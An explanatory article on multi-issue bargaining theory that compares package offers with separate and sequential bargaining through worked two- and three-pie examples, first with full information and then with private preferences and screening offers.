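# Package Deals and Issue-by-Issue Offers in Bargaining When Preferences Are Private

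## Bargaining over one issue and over several

In multi-issue bargaining, the parties have more than one matter to settle. An employer and a recruit have to agree on salary, contract length, perks and perhaps a non-compete clause, and a chip company and its supplier on licences and maintenance. Theorists usually reduce such talks to two parties dividing each of a few "pies" between them.

Alice and Bob are dividing two pies. Alice values the whole of the first pie at 1 and the whole of the second at 2, while Bob values the first at 2 and the second at 1. If they cut both pies in half, each gets a value of 1.5. If Alice takes all of the second pie and Bob takes all of the first, each gets 2. To reach that division, each has to give up the pie that the other values more, but neither knows how much the other values each pie. Should Alice make one offer on both pies, which Bob must accept or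 reject as a whole, or should they bargain over one pie at a time?

In *Multi-Issue Negotiation with Deadlines*, Fatima, Wooldridge and Jennings (2006) conclude that a joint offer on all issues is best for each party, whether or not the two know each other's preferences. Lang and Rosenthal (2001), in *Bargaining Piecemeal or All at Once?*, conclude that a rule requiring every offer to cover all issues may harm one party or both. These conclusions conflict less than they seem to, because Fatima and colleagues compare joint offers with separate talks, while Lang and Rosenthal compare them with the freedom to make an offer on any subset of the issues.

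### The procedures

Under the package procedure, one side proposes a division of every pie, and the other side accepts or rejects the whole offer. The parties therefore agree on every issue or on none.

Under simultaneous separate bargaining, Alice and Bob start negotiating over all the pies in the first round, but they make and answer offers on each pie separately. Bob can accept Alice's offer on the first pie and reject her offer on the second.

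Under sequential bargaining, the parties agree on how to divide one pie before they start bargaining over the next. Models differ in when these agreements take effect. In the version of Fatima and colleagues, each party collects its share of a pie as soon as the two agree on it, and the remaining pies lose value in the meantime. *Multiple-issue bargaining and axiomatic solutions*, a more abstract treatment, distinguishes four procedures. In one of them, the parties also go issue by issue, but no agreement takes effect until they have resolved every issue. The parties can also combine procedures. For example, they can sort ten issues into three groups, bargain over each group as a package, and take the groups in parallel or in turn.

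The package procedure differs from the freedom to offer bundles, as an example from Jackson, Sonnenschein and Xing (2016), in *A Theory of Efficient Negotiations*, shows. Alice owns four rugs, and Bob may buy some or all of them. She values two at 0 and two at 8, he values two at 2 and two at 10, and each of the four possible pairings of values occurs once. If Bob buys all four, he receives rugs worth 24 to him and Alice gives up rugs worth 16 to her, a joint gain of 8. But one of those rugs is worth 8 to Alice and only 2 to Bob. If she keeps it and sells the other three, the joint gain rises to 14, but an all-or-nothing offer on the four rugs rules out that deal.

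Jackson and his co-authors therefore study a much freer offer. Alice names a price for every subset of the rugs, fifteen prices in all, and if Bob accepts the list, he picks the subset he wants. In *Beyond Dividing the Pie*, Bochet, Khanna and Siegenthaler (2023) gave laboratory subjects a similar freedom. Subjects in one condition could price any combination of three items, including single items, while those in the other could only price each item separately. Evidence that this freedom helps does not show that an all-or-nothing rule helps, which is what people who cite these results in favour of "the package" often need to show.

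### One pie, solved from the last round

Every bargaining procedure requires rules for making offers, and most of the literature uses the alternating-offers game from *Perfect Equilibrium in a Bargaining Model* (Rubinstein, 1982). One party proposes a division, and the other either accepts it or rejects it and makes a proposal in the next round. The parties take turns proposing until one accepts, which ends the game.

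Discounting and a deadline push the parties towards agreement. The discount factor, δ, is the fraction of its value that a pie keeps from one round to the next, so a pie worth 1 in round one is worth δ in round two and δ² in round three. The deadline is round *n*, and if the parties have not agreed by then, both get nothing.

Let δ be 1/2, let Alice propose first, and suppose for now that both players know everything about the game. We find her offer by working back from the last round, a method that Fatima and colleagues take from the economist Ingolf Ståhl's 1972 work.

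With a deadline of one round, Bob gets nothing if he rejects Alice's offer. She proposes to keep the whole pie, a share of 1, and he accepts.

With a deadline of two rounds, Bob makes the last offer. If he rejects Alice's offer in round one, he will take the whole remaining pie, worth 1/2, in round two. That 1/2 is his continuation value, the payoff he expects from rejecting. Alice has to match it, so she offers him 1/2 and keeps 1/2.

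With three rounds the last offer is hers again.

- In round three the pie is worth 1/4, and Alice would take all of it.
- In round two the pie is worth 1/2. Bob would have to leave Alice the 1/4 she could get by waiting, and would keep 1/4 himself.
- In round one the pie is worth 1. Alice has to leave Bob that 1/4, and she keeps 3/4.

In each case Bob accepts an offer that leaves him exactly as well off as refusing. Osborne (2018) shows why the equilibrium requires this in *Microeconomic Theory II*, a set of lecture slides. If Bob accepted only offers strictly above 1/2 in the two-round game, Alice would have no best offer, because she could always replace an offer above 1/2 with a slightly smaller one that he would still accept.

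The pattern behind the numbers is simple. In a game of *n* rounds, the first proposer has to leave the other party δ times what a first proposer would get in a game of *n* − 1 rounds. Repeated substitution gives the alternating sum that Fatima and colleagues state for the first proposer's share:

$$1 - \delta + \delta^2 - \delta^3 + \dots + (-1)^{n-1}\delta^{n-1}$$

For δ = 1/2, Alice's share is 1, 1/2, 3/4, 5/8 and 11/16 in games of one to five rounds, respectively. She does better when the number of rounds is odd, because she then makes the last offer as well as the first, but this advantage shrinks as the number of rounds increases.

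Rubinstein's game has no deadline and therefore no last round to work back from, so it needs a different argument. After a rejection, the parties face the same game with the roles reversed and a smaller pie. If the proposer's share is *x* in every such game, then *x* must equal 1 − δ*x*, which gives *x* = 1/(1 + δ). For δ = 1/2 that is 2/3, the limit of the sequence above. As δ approaches 1 and the parties lose almost nothing by waiting, the proposer's share approaches one half.

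Bluffing does not work under this reasoning. Bob could announce that he will refuse anything below 0.9, but once Alice offers him 1/2 in the two-round game, he gains nothing by refusing, and she knows it. Strategies that remain best replies at every point of the game, including points that play never reaches, form a subgame perfect equilibrium. In this equilibrium, the parties in all the games above agree in round one, because Alice can work out exactly how little Bob will accept.

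### Types, beliefs and equilibrium

Now suppose Alice doesn't know Bob's preferences. The standard approach is to give Bob a type, a private characteristic drawn from a list that both parties know, with probabilities that both parties know. In the model of Fatima and colleagues, a type is a set of weights that represent a party's priorities across the issues. One of their examples has two types. A party of the first type values the two pies at 1 and 2, and a party of the second values them at 5 and 1. Bob knows his type, but Alice knows only the probability of each, say 1 in 10 and 9 in 10. These probabilities are called her beliefs.

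The equilibrium ideas are easier to see in the two-round game with one pie, where Bob's secret is now how patient he is. A pie in round two is worth 1/2 to him if he is patient and only 1/4 if he is impatient. Alice believes he is impatient with probability 0.9. She could offer him 1/2, which either type accepts, and keep 1/2 for certain. Or she could offer him 1/4, which only the impatient type accepts, and keep 3/4. If Bob is patient, he refuses, takes the whole pie in round two and leaves her with nothing. The risky offer is worth 0.9 × 3/4 = 0.675 to her on average, more than the certain 1/2, so she makes it. Game theorists call this a screening offer because only some types accept it.

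After Bob answers, Alice revises her beliefs by Bayes' rule, which weighs each type by how likely that type was to give that answer. Here only the patient type refuses, so a refusal raises the probability that Bob is patient from 0.1 to 1. If the impatient type also refused one time in nine, a refusal would raise it only to 0.5. In a longer game, Alice would use her new belief to choose her next offer.

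In a perfect Bayesian equilibrium, each party's strategy is a best reply at every point given its beliefs, and the beliefs follow from the strategies by Bayes' rule wherever the rule applies. Alice's offer of 1/4, the two types' different answers to it, and her certainty after a refusal form one such equilibrium.

The proviso "wherever the rule applies" matters because Bayes' rule is undefined after an action that no type should take. If Alice had offered 0.6 and Bob had refused, the calculation would have been zero divided by zero, because neither type should refuse 0.6. The modeller then has to stipulate what Alice believes, and different stipulations can support quite different equilibria. Sequential equilibrium, the concept that Fatima and colleagues use, narrows the choice a little. It requires the beliefs to be the limit of those that would arise if the parties made every possible mistake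 with some tiny probability, as that probability shrinks to zero.

Bargaining can end inefficiently even when neither party makes a mistake. An outcome is ex post efficient if, once both types are known, no other outcome would have been better for one party and no worse for the other. Alice's screening offer is a sensible gamble, but one time in ten it leads to an outcome that is not ex post efficient. In that case, patient Bob gets a late pie worth 1/2 to him and Alice gets nothing, whereas an even split in round one would have given each of them 1/2.

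Bargainers can waste value through a poor agreement as well as through delay. Chang, Hwang and Krasa (2024), in *Integrative Negotiation*, retell a story from a 1925 lecture by the management theorist Mary Parker Follett, in which two sisters who both need an orange cut it in half, then find out that one wanted only the peel and the other only the juice. Their talks did not break down, but each sister got only half of what she could have had. Pratt and Zeckhauser (1992), in *Multidimensional Bargains and the Desirability of Ex Post Inefficiency*, describe such outcomes as off the contract curve, which is the set of allocations that no further exchange could improve for both sides.

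### What may be private

The sisters hid or failed to mention their priorities, while Bob, in the screening example, hid his patience. Models of multi-issue bargaining differ in which information they assume is private, and a result proved under one assumption may not hold under another.

When only priorities are private, both parties want every pie and both know it, so any division that gives each of them something is better for both than no deal. Alice does not know which pie Bob would rather have. If she guesses wrong, Bob may refuse her offer, or they may agree on a split that misses some of the available gain, but neither can end up with a deal worse than none. The theorems of Fatima and colleagues concern this case.

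When the parties are unsure whether an issue offers any gain from trade, they have to find out what to trade as well as at what price. In the simplest version of the rug example, Alice values a rug at 0 or 8, Bob values it at 2 or 10, and all four pairings are equally likely. If they trade only when Bob values the rug more, the average gain across the four pairings is 3.5. In one of the four, the rug is worth more to Alice, so she should keep it. Bochet and colleagues give the example of a semiconductor company negotiating with its suppliers over technology licensing (large gains), maintenance services (smaller gains) and subsequent contracts (no gains).

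The parties may still know the maximum joint gain without knowing which deal produces it. In the four-rug example, both sides can work out that the right set of trades yields 14, but neither can tell which rugs to include. A dean and a prospective professor may similarly have a fair idea of what the appointment is worth but little idea whether to give way on salary or teaching load. For this case, Jackson, Sonnenschein and colleagues (2025) prove in *Negotiations with Multidimensional Uncertainty and the Efficiency of Integrated Deals* that efficient trade is possible if the rules allow rich enough offers, and that every equilibrium is inefficient if the parties negotiate each good separately.

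A model can also include issues that offer no gains from agreement, with both parties knowing which issues those are. *Optimal Negotiation of Multiple Issues in Incomplete Information Settings* (Fatima, Wooldridge and Jennings, 2004) distinguishes issues that have a zone of agreement, a range of outcomes that both sides prefer to no deal, from issues that do not. With two issues there are four cases: both have a zone of agreement, only the first does, only the second does, or neither does. Each party knows the other's reserve price, the worst price it would accept, and so can tell which case it is in. It does not know the other's deadline, discount factor or utility function.

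Patience matters even with a single pie. When the parties discount at different rates, Alice's share in Rubinstein's game without a deadline is (1 − *d*<sub>B</sub>)/(1 − *d*<sub>A</sub>*d*<sub>B</sub>), where *d*<sub>A</sub> and *d*<sub>B</sub> are her discount factor and Bob's. If both are 1/2, she gets 2/3. If Bob's is 0.9 and hers is still 1/2, she gets 2/11. In Rubinstein's other version of the game, each round costs each party a fixed sum, and the first proposer takes the whole pie if their cost is even slightly lower than the other party's. A party therefore has good reason to seem patient, and turning down a decent offer is one way to do it. Fatima and colleagues (2006) assume that both parties have the same discount factor for each pie and know it. They leave uncertainty about discount factors to future work, so their case for the package does not cover talks in which one party doesn't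 know how patient the other is.

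## Package and separate offers when preferences are known

Fatima and colleagues first assume that Alice and Bob know everything about each other, including how much each values each pie. Neither can learn anything from an offer or a refusal, so any advantage of the package deal must come from trade-offs across issues.

### Conceding the cheapest pie first

Utility in this model is additive, so a division's value to Alice is the sum of her shares of the pies, each multiplied by her weight for that pie. With the weights from the opening example, 1 and 2, a quarter of the first pie and all of the second are worth 2.25 to her.

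As with one pie, the parties work back from the last round, and each proposer leaves the other party exactly its continuation value. With one pie only one offer does that, but with several pies many packages do, and the proposer looks for the one that costs least. Suppose Alice proposes in round *t*, when each pie has shrunk to δ<sup>*t*−1</sup>, and Bob's continuation value is *V*. She chooses her shares *x*<sub>c</sub> to solve

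$$\max \sum_c w^A_c x_c \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_c w^B_c\,(\delta^{t-1}-x_c)=V, \quad 0\le x_c\le \delta^{t-1}$$

where $w^A_c$ and $w^B_c$ are the weights that Alice and Bob put on pie *c*.

A greedy rule solves this problem. Alice imagines that she holds every pie, ranks the pies by the ratio of her weight to Bob's, and concedes them one by one, starting with the lowest ratio, until Bob has *V*. The ratio is the utility she gives up for each unit that Bob gains. She cuts at most one pie. The same rule solves the fractional knapsack problem in computer science, in which someone fills a bag of limited capacity with divisible goods, taking those worth most per kilo first.

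No other package can do better, because Alice could improve it with a swap. Suppose she has conceded part of a pie with a ratio of 3 and kept part of a pie with a ratio of 1. She can take back enough of the first pie to lower Bob's utility by 0.1, which raises hers by 0.3. She can then give him enough of the second to make up his loss, which lowers her utility by 0.1. Bob is as well off as before, and Alice is 0.2 better off.

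In the opening example, Alice's weights on the two pies are 1 and 2, and Bob's are 2 and 1. Suppose there are two rounds, δ = 1/2, and Alice proposes first. If Bob refuses, he takes both pies in round two, when they are worth 1.5 to him. The ratio of Alice's weight to Bob's is 1/2 for the first pie and 2 for the second, so she concedes from the first. She offers him three quarters of it, which is also worth 1.5 to him, and keeps the remaining quarter and the whole second pie, worth 2.25 to her. If they bargained over each pie separately, they would split both in half and get 1.5 each.

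If Bob's weights were 2 and 4 instead, Alice's ratio would be 1/2 for both pies. She would end up with 1.5 whichever pie she conceded from first, the same as she gets from separate talks. Bundling creates a gain only when the two parties weigh the pies in different proportions.

This result also depends partly on the assumption that utility is additive, meaning that a slice of one pie is worth the same to Alice however much she gets of the others. That assumption would be wrong for a recruit who minds a non-compete clause less when the salary is high. Fatima and colleagues note that when utilities are not linear, a proposer may have to approximate the best package, and the outcome may then no longer be efficient.

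### Three pies and two rounds

The main numerical example has three pies, two rounds and δ = 1/2. Alice moves first and gives the pies weights of 1, 2 and 3, while Bob gives them weights of 1, 0.5 and 0.25. Both give the first pie the same weight, but Alice values the third far more than Bob does.

If Bob refuses a package, he takes all three pies in round two, when they are worth half of 1.75, or 0.875, to him. Alice values the three pies at 1, 4 and 12 times what Bob does, so she gives him his 0.875 entirely from the first pie. She keeps an eighth of that pie and all of the other two, which are worth 5.125 to her in total.

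If Alice and Bob bargain over the third pie separately, Alice can still trade between the first two, on which Bob's continuation value is 0.75. She gives him three quarters of the first pie and keeps a share worth 2.25 to her. They cut the third pie in half, and the halves are worth 1.5 to her and 0.125 to Bob. If they also bargain over the first two pies separately, they cut every pie in half.

| How they bargain | Alice | Bob |
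|---|---|---|
| All three pies in one package | 5.125 | 0.875 |
| First two together, third separately | 3.75 | 0.875 |
| Each pie separately | 3 | 0.875 |

In the last round the proposer takes every pie, so no one trades, and waiting is worth 0.875 to Bob under any procedure. A package offer lets Alice match that amount while giving up less of her own payoff. She keeps the gain, and his payoff stays the same. If Bob moved first, he would have to leave Alice 3. He could do this by giving her the third pie, which would leave him 1.5 instead of the 0.875 he gets from separate talks. With two rounds, then, "best for both" means better for the proposer and no worse for the other side.

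### Longer deadlines

A third round gives Bob a share of the gain, because he would propose in round two and could make his own trade-offs.

In round three Alice would take everything, worth 6/4 = 1.5 to her, so Bob has to offer her 1.5 in round two. The third pie, now half its original size, is worth 1.5 to her and 0.125 to him, so he gives it up and keeps the other two, worth 0.75 to him. Alice therefore has to offer him 0.75 in round one. She gives him that from the first pie and keeps the rest, worth 5.25 to her. In separate talks she would get three quarters of every pie, worth 4.5 to her, and he would get the remaining quarter, worth 0.4375 to him.

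The same calculation for other deadlines gives these payoffs:

| Rounds | Alice, package | Alice, separate | Bob, package | Bob, separate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 5.125 | 3 | 0.875 | 0.875 |
| 3 | 5.25 | 4.5 | 0.75 | 0.438 |
| 4 | 5.232 | 3.75 | 0.768 | 0.656 |
| 5 | 5.234 | 4.125 | 0.766 | 0.547 |
| No deadline | 5.234 | 4 | 0.766 | 0.583 |

With three or more rounds, both players do strictly better with the package deal. Their payoffs under the package also stabilize almost immediately as rounds are added, while in separate negotiations Alice's payoff keeps jumping depending on who proposes last.

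### Why the package is never worse than separate pies

Fatima and colleagues argue that these numbers reflect a general result, in which neither party can do worse under the package because it allows trade-offs that separate talks rule out. The argument is incomplete because trade-offs also raise what the other party can get by refusing. In the three-round example, the package raises Bob's continuation value from 0.4375 to 0.75, and Alice has to match the higher figure. A full proof would need to show that what Alice saves through trade-offs always offsets this increase.

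They do, if the alternative is to bargain over every pie separately. The proof rests on one offer that a proposer can always make.

Each party's weights are scaled to sum to one, and both parties apply the same discount factor δ to every pie. Let *P*(*t*) be the proposer's payoff in round *t*, as a fraction of what all the pies are worth to the proposer in that round. If Alice proposes in round *t*, Bob would propose in round *t* + 1, so his continuation value is δ*P*(*t* + 1). In round *t* + 1, Bob would leave Alice δ*P*(*t* + 2), since she would propose in round *t* + 2.

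Alice can now blend two divisions of the pies. She puts weight 1 − δ on "I take everything" and weight δ on the division that Bob would propose next round. If δ is 1/2 and Bob would leave her 40 per cent of some pie, she asks for 0.5 + 0.2, or 70 per cent of it. Bob gets nothing from the first component and δ*P*(*t* + 1) from the second, which is exactly his continuation value, so he accepts. Alice gets 1 − δ from the first component and δ times δ*P*(*t* + 2) from the second. She may have a better offer available, but she need not settle for less:

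$$P(t)\;\ge\;1-\delta+\delta^2P(t+2)$$

With separate pies, the proposer's share *s*(*t*) of each pie is 1 − δ*s*(*t* + 1), and *s*(*t* + 1) is 1 − δ*s*(*t* + 2). Substitution gives the same relation with an equals sign:

$$s(t)=1-\delta+\delta^2s(t+2)$$

Both sequences have the same starting points, because the proposer takes everything in round *n* and nobody gets anything after it. Working back from there two rounds at a time shows that *P*(*t*) is at least *s*(*t*) in every round. Alice, who proposes in round one, gets *P*(1), which is at least *s*(1). Bob gets δ*P*(2), which is at least δ*s*(2). So neither is worse off with the package than with separate offers, whatever the deadline.

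The blend gives Bob today the same amount of each pie that he would have taken tomorrow, and Alice keeps the rest, including what a day's delay would have destroyed. Stated in amounts of pie, the argument also works when some pies shrink faster than others, as long as Alice and Bob agree on how fast each one shrinks.

In the three-round example, Alice can improve on the blended offer by trading a share of one pie for a share of another. In round two Bob would give Alice the whole third pie and keep the other two, so in her blended offer she asks for half of the first pie, half of the second and all of the third. That is worth 4.5 to her, the same as her payoff from separate talks, and leaves Bob with 0.75. She can then take Bob's half of the second pie, worth 1 to her and 0.25 to him, and give him another quarter of the first pie in return. This keeps Bob at 0.75 and raises her payoff to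 5.25.

To construct the blend, Alice must know which division Bob would propose next. His proposal depends on his weights, so the proof does not work if they are private.

### When one side prefers a smaller bundle

Fatima and colleagues make the same claim when comparing the package with any grouping of the issues. The claim is true with two rounds, because the responder's continuation value is the same under every grouping, but it can fail with three.

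Let Alice's weights on the three pies be 1, 2 and 1, and Bob's 1, 0.4 and 1, with δ = 1/2 and Alice moving first. Suppose they bargain over all three pies as one package. In round three Alice would take everything, which would have shrunk to a value of 1 for her. In round two Bob could get her to agree by offering the second pie, then worth exactly 1 to her, and keep the first and third, worth 1 to him. In round one she therefore has to leave him a payoff of 1. She gives him the first pie and keeps the other two, for a payoff of 3.

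Suppose instead that they bundle the first two pies and bargain over the third separately. On the third pie, Alice gets 3/4 and Bob gets 1/4. If bargaining over the bundle reached round two, Bob would have to leave Alice 0.75. He could do this out of the second pie and would keep 0.55. Alice therefore gives him the same 0.55 out of the first pie and keeps 2.45. Across all three pies, she gets 3.2 and he gets 0.8.

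So Alice prefers the smaller bundle and Bob prefers the full package. With everything in one offer, Bob could trade the pie he hardly values for shares of the third pie as well as the first, which makes his refusal more credible. Alice gains nothing in return, because her ratio is 1 for both the first and third pies, so trading one for the other doesn't help her. If they separated all three pies, she would get 3 and he would get 0.6, consistent with the proof. Neither does worse with the package than with complete separation, but one of them may do better still with a partial bundle.

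### One pie after another

Sequential bargaining adds delay to the loss of trade-offs. In the model of Fatima and colleagues, the parties settle one pie per round.

If the parties in the three-pie example bargain over one pie at a time, with two rounds for each, they still cut every pie in half. But the second pie has lost half its value by the time they reach it, and the third has lost three quarters. In numerical order, Alice gets 1.375 and Bob about 0.656, compared with 3 and 0.875 from simultaneous separate talks. In reverse order, she gets 2.125 and he gets 0.375. Each party therefore wants to start with the pie they value most.

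Fatima and colleagues conclude that both parties do better in simultaneous talks than in sequential ones. Their calculation treats each pie as a separate game, with the second simply starting later. But in sequential talks, a refusal on the first pie also delays the second, and each party can use that delay against the other.

Flamini, in *Strategic Effects and Incentives in Multi-issue Bargaining Games*, builds the connection into the model. There is no deadline, each party collects its share of a pie on agreement, and whoever accepts the offer on the first pie makes the opening offer on the second. Suppose Alice and Bob play this game with the two pies of the opening example, δ = 1/2 and a wait of one round between settling one pie and starting on the next. Solving it for both orders, and comparing the results with the other procedures when there is no deadline, gives:

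| How they bargain | Alice | Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Package | 2.40 | 1.20 |
| Both pies at once, separately | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| Second pie first | 2.17 | 0.67 |
| First pie first | 0.96 | 1.08 |

The package figures come from an equation like the one in Rubinstein's game. Alice gives Bob his share from the first pie and loses half a unit for each unit he gains, so the proposer's payoff *P* must equal 3 − δ*P*/2. As δ approaches 1, both parties' payoffs approach 2, which is what they get when each takes the whole of their favourite pie.

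When the second pie comes first, Alice demands all of it and Bob accepts, because the other pie, which he values more, would shrink if he refused. Alice gets 2.17, compared with 2 from simultaneous separate talks. Bob also does better than in simultaneous talks when the order suits him. So when a refusal delays everything that follows, simultaneous talks are not always better than sequential talks for both parties. In this example, though, each still prefers the package to their favourite order.

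In such a game, becoming more patient can leave a party worse off, whereas it helps when there is only one pie. Suppose Alice becomes more patient about the wait between pies, so that the second pie loses less of its value to her. She then concedes more on the first pie to reach the second sooner. Flamini finds that this concession leaves Alice worse off if neither party takes a whole pie in the first stage and she is less patient than Bob about the wait between offers.

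Fershtman's *The importance of the agenda in bargaining* (1990) is an early analysis of how the order of issues affects the outcome. The parties know each other's preferences and divide two pies in an order fixed in advance. Fershtman shows which order each party prefers when they disagree about which issue matters more, and that the outcome may be inefficient. Negotiators who argue over the agenda may therefore be arguing over what each party gets.

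The bargainers sometimes agree on the order of issues. In Flamini's model, both may want to start with the same issue if both consider it more important, and both may want to postpone an issue that is likely to delay agreement on the others.

### Letting the parties choose the agenda

The analysis so far assumes that the procedure is already fixed. In *Multi-issue Bargaining with Endogenous Agenda*, Inderst (2000) studies a model in which the parties choose what to bargain over next. They discount the future but have no deadline. According to Fatima and colleagues' summary, Inderst also finds the package best, although each procedure has several equilibria.

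When there are several equilibria, Alice can no longer use backward reasoning to work out what Bob will accept. In and Serrano found a great many equilibria when the proposer can choose which pie to raise but can raise only one at a time. If the parties lose little by waiting, some of these equilibria involve delay, even though the parties know each other's preferences. In *Agenda restrictions in multi-issue bargaining (II)* (2003), they then allowed offers on any subset of the open issues and worked out exactly when the agreement is unique.

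If Alice may raise only one pie at a time, the order that lets her keep the most can change as the payoff she leaves Bob rises. The curve that plots the most she can keep against Bob's payoff may then have a dent where she switches orders, and the equilibrium conditions can have more than one solution. Flamini, in *A Note on Agenda Restrictions in Multi-issue Bargaining*, shows that the dent can disappear if time passes between settling one pie and starting on the next, provided both parties value the same pie more by a wide enough margin. Suppose a pie keeps 0.9 of its value from one offer to the next and 0.8 over the longer break between pies, and Alice values the first pie three times as much as the second. If Bob values the first pie between about 1.8 and 3 times as much as the second, the equilibrium is unique, and they start with the pie that both value more. The break between pies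 can therefore remove the multiple equilibria, but it does not restore the trade-offs that a package allows.

Busch and Horstmann (1997), in *Bargaining Frictions, Bargaining Procedures and Implied Costs in Multiple‐Issue Bargaining*, find that the parties disagree about whether to bundle when each agreement takes effect as soon as they reach it. In that case, a party loses a different amount by refusing an offer on one issue than by refusing an offer on all of them, and these losses affect what each party can demand. Busch and Horstmann find similar conflicts in some models where each round of talks costs a fixed sum. Their result does not contradict the mixture proof, because their two pies become available at different times. The proof requires every pie to be available from the first round, so that Alice can offer Bob his share of each today.

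In *Delays and Partial Agreements in Multi-Issue Bargaining*, Acharya and Ortner (2012) find that two parties with opposite priorities may put off an issue they could settle now until they can settle a second one too. Suppose Alice and Bob have the weights of the opening example, δ is 0.9, and the second pie arrives in round two. If they halve each pie as it arrives, Alice gets 0.5 + 0.9 = 1.4 and Bob gets 1 + 0.45 = 1.45. If they wait until round two and each take their favourite pie, both get 1.8. It would be better still for Bob to take the first pie at once and Alice the second when it arrives, but once Bob has eaten the first pie, he has no reason to let her have all of the second. Acharya and Ortner also find that if the rules allow partial agreements, the parties always settle at least part of the first issue straight away, and may keep the rest to trade with later.

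## How private priorities change a package offer

Suppose now that Alice doesn't know Bob's weights. If they bargain over a single pie, she doesn't need to. Say there are two rounds, δ = 1/2, and Bob values the whole pie at *w*. If he accepts a share *y*, he gets *wy*. If he refuses, he takes everything in round two, when the pie has halved, and gets *w*/2. He therefore accepts when

$$w\,y \;\ge\; \tfrac{1}{2}\,w$$

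and *w* cancels. Bob accepts half the pie whether the whole is worth 1 or 100 to him. The same happens with longer deadlines, because everything he could get later is also a share of the pie multiplied by *w*. In simultaneous separate bargaining, then, Alice makes the offers she would make if she knew Bob's weights, and they agree in round one.

This works because Bob loses a fraction of the pie's value when he refuses. If he lost a fixed amount instead, his weight would matter even with one pie. Suppose Bob could refuse, lose 0.1 and take the whole, unshrunken pie in the next round. He would accept 90 per cent today if the pie were worth 1 to him, but would insist on 99 per cent if it were worth 10.

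With two pies in a package, Bob compares sums. If Alice offers him *y*<sub>1</sub> of the first pie and *y*<sub>2</sub> of the second, he accepts when

$$w_1y_1+w_2y_2 \;\ge\; \tfrac{1}{2}\,(w_1+w_2)$$

Multiplying both weights by the same number still changes nothing, so weights of (1, 2) and (10, 20) are the same type. But the ratio between the weights now matters, and Alice has to guess it. Suppose she offers Bob three fifths of the first pie and none of the second. If his weights are (5, 1), the offer is worth 3 to him, exactly what he would get by refusing. If his weights are (1, 2), it is worth 0.6, and he would get 1.5 by refusing.

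### A safe offer and a risky one

Fatima and colleagues use these two types in their main example with private preferences. The example has two pies, two rounds and δ = 1/2. Alice, whose weights are (1, 2), moves first. She believes Bob's weights are (5, 1) with probability 0.9 and (1, 2) with probability 0.1.

Alice could make an offer that a (1, 2) Bob would accept, which must be worth at least 1.5 to him. Since he and Alice have the same weights, the pies are worth 3 in total to each of them, and she can keep at most 1.5. Fatima and colleagues have her give him the whole first pie and a quarter of the second. A (5, 1) Bob would accept this too, because it is worth 5.25 to him and he needs only 3. This is a pooling offer, one that every type accepts, and it guarantees Alice 1.5.

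Or she could make an offer that only a (5, 1) Bob would accept. He needs a share worth 3 to him, and she gives up the least by offering three fifths of the first pie, which is worth 0.6 to her. She keeps the other two fifths and the whole second pie, worth 2.4 to her in total. A (1, 2) Bob refuses this offer, takes both shrunken pies in round two and leaves her with nothing. On average the offer is worth 0.9 × 2.4 = 2.16 to her, so she makes it.

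| Alice's offer to Bob | Value to a (1, 2) Bob | Value to a (5, 1) Bob | Alice's average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of the first pie, a quarter of the second | 1.5, accepts | 5.25, accepts | 1.5 |
| Three fifths of the first pie | 0.6, refuses | 3, accepts | 2.16 |

The screening offer is better for Alice when the probability of a (5, 1) Bob is above 1.5/2.4, or 0.625. If she could see Bob's weights before making her offer, she would get 2.4 nine times in ten and 1.5 the rest of the time, an average of 2.31. Not knowing them lowers her average by 0.15. The average joint loss is also 0.15, because a (1, 2) Bob gets 1.5 whether Alice offers it to him in round one or he takes it in round two.

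Separate bargaining avoids the failed offer but leaves the two parties with half of each pie. The payoffs under the different procedures are:

| How they bargain | Alice, on average | Bob, if (1, 2) | Bob, if (5, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Package | 2.16 | 1.5 | 3 |
| Both pies at once, separately | 1.5 | 1.5 | 3 |
| First pie, then second | 1 | 1 | 2.75 |
| Second pie, then first | 1.25 | 1.25 | 1.75 |

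The two sequential rows assume that each pie has its own two rounds of bargaining, that Alice makes the first offer on both, and that the parties treat each pie as a separate game. The parties split the pie they start with equally, then split the other equally after it has lost half its value.

If refusing an offer on the first pie also delayed the second, Bob's weights would matter again, even though each offer covers only one pie. A (5, 1) Bob would refuse anything less than 47.5 per cent of the first pie, while a (1, 2) Bob would accept 25 per cent to reach the second pie sooner. Alice would have to guess how much he wanted to avoid the delay. Given her beliefs, she would offer 47.5 per cent, which both types would accept, and would finish with 1.025.

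In the two-round game, a (5, 1) Bob could gain if Alice thought him less likely to be a (5, 1). If that probability fell to 0.5, she would switch to the pooling offer, which gives him up to 5.25. His gain depends on which pooling package she offers, but the choice makes no difference to her. Any package that gives a (1, 2) Bob exactly 1.5 leaves her with 1.5, and a (5, 1) Bob will accept it if it includes at least half of the first pie. Half of each pie meets both conditions but gives a (5, 1) Bob only 3. Fatima and colleagues happen to pick the package that is best for him.

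A third round makes Alice more cautious. Suppose Bob knows her weights. She can take everything in round three, which is worth 0.75 to her, so he has to leave her that much in round two. The pooling offer then gives her 2.25. The screening offer gives her 2.475 if Bob accepts and 0.75 if he refuses, or 2.30 on average. She still prefers the screening offer by a small margin, but would switch if the probability of a (5, 1) Bob fell below about 0.87. She loses less from a refusal than she did with two rounds, but the pooling offer has improved by more.

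### One candidate offer for each type

Fatima and colleagues extend the backward reasoning of the earlier games to find the proposer's offer when there are more types and rounds. Suppose there are *r* possible types and Alice, who is type *i*, proposes in round *t*.

1. In the last round, whoever proposes takes every pie.
2. In an earlier round, Alice works out what each type of Bob expects to get if he refuses. For each type she then finds the package that gives him exactly that at the least cost to herself, using the greedy rule. This gives her *r* candidate offers.
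3. She works out the average value of each candidate, allowing for the types that would refuse it.
4. She proposes the candidate with the highest average.
5. Bob accepts if the offer is worth at least as much to him as refusing.
6. If he refuses, Alice rules out the type she was aiming at, adjusts the other probabilities by Bayes' rule and repeats the calculation when it is next her turn.

The third step has a simple formula. The average value of the offer aimed at type *j* is

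$$E(i,j,t)=\sum_{e=1}^{r}P(e)\,F(i,j,e,t)$$

where *P*(*e*) is the probability that Bob is really of type *e*. If type *e* would accept the offer, *F* is what Alice keeps. If he would refuse it, *F* is what she expects from the next round. In the example, the offer aimed at a (5, 1) Bob has an *F* of 2.4 when Bob is a (5, 1) and 0 when he is a (1, 2).

From the sixth step, Fatima and colleagues derive a limit on delay. Alice proposes in rounds 1, 3, 5 and so on, and each refusal removes at least one type from her list. After *r* − 1 refusals only one type remains, and her next offer comes in round 2*r* − 1. The parties therefore agree by that round or by the deadline *n*, whichever comes first:

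$$t_{\text{latest}}=\min(2r-1,\;n)$$

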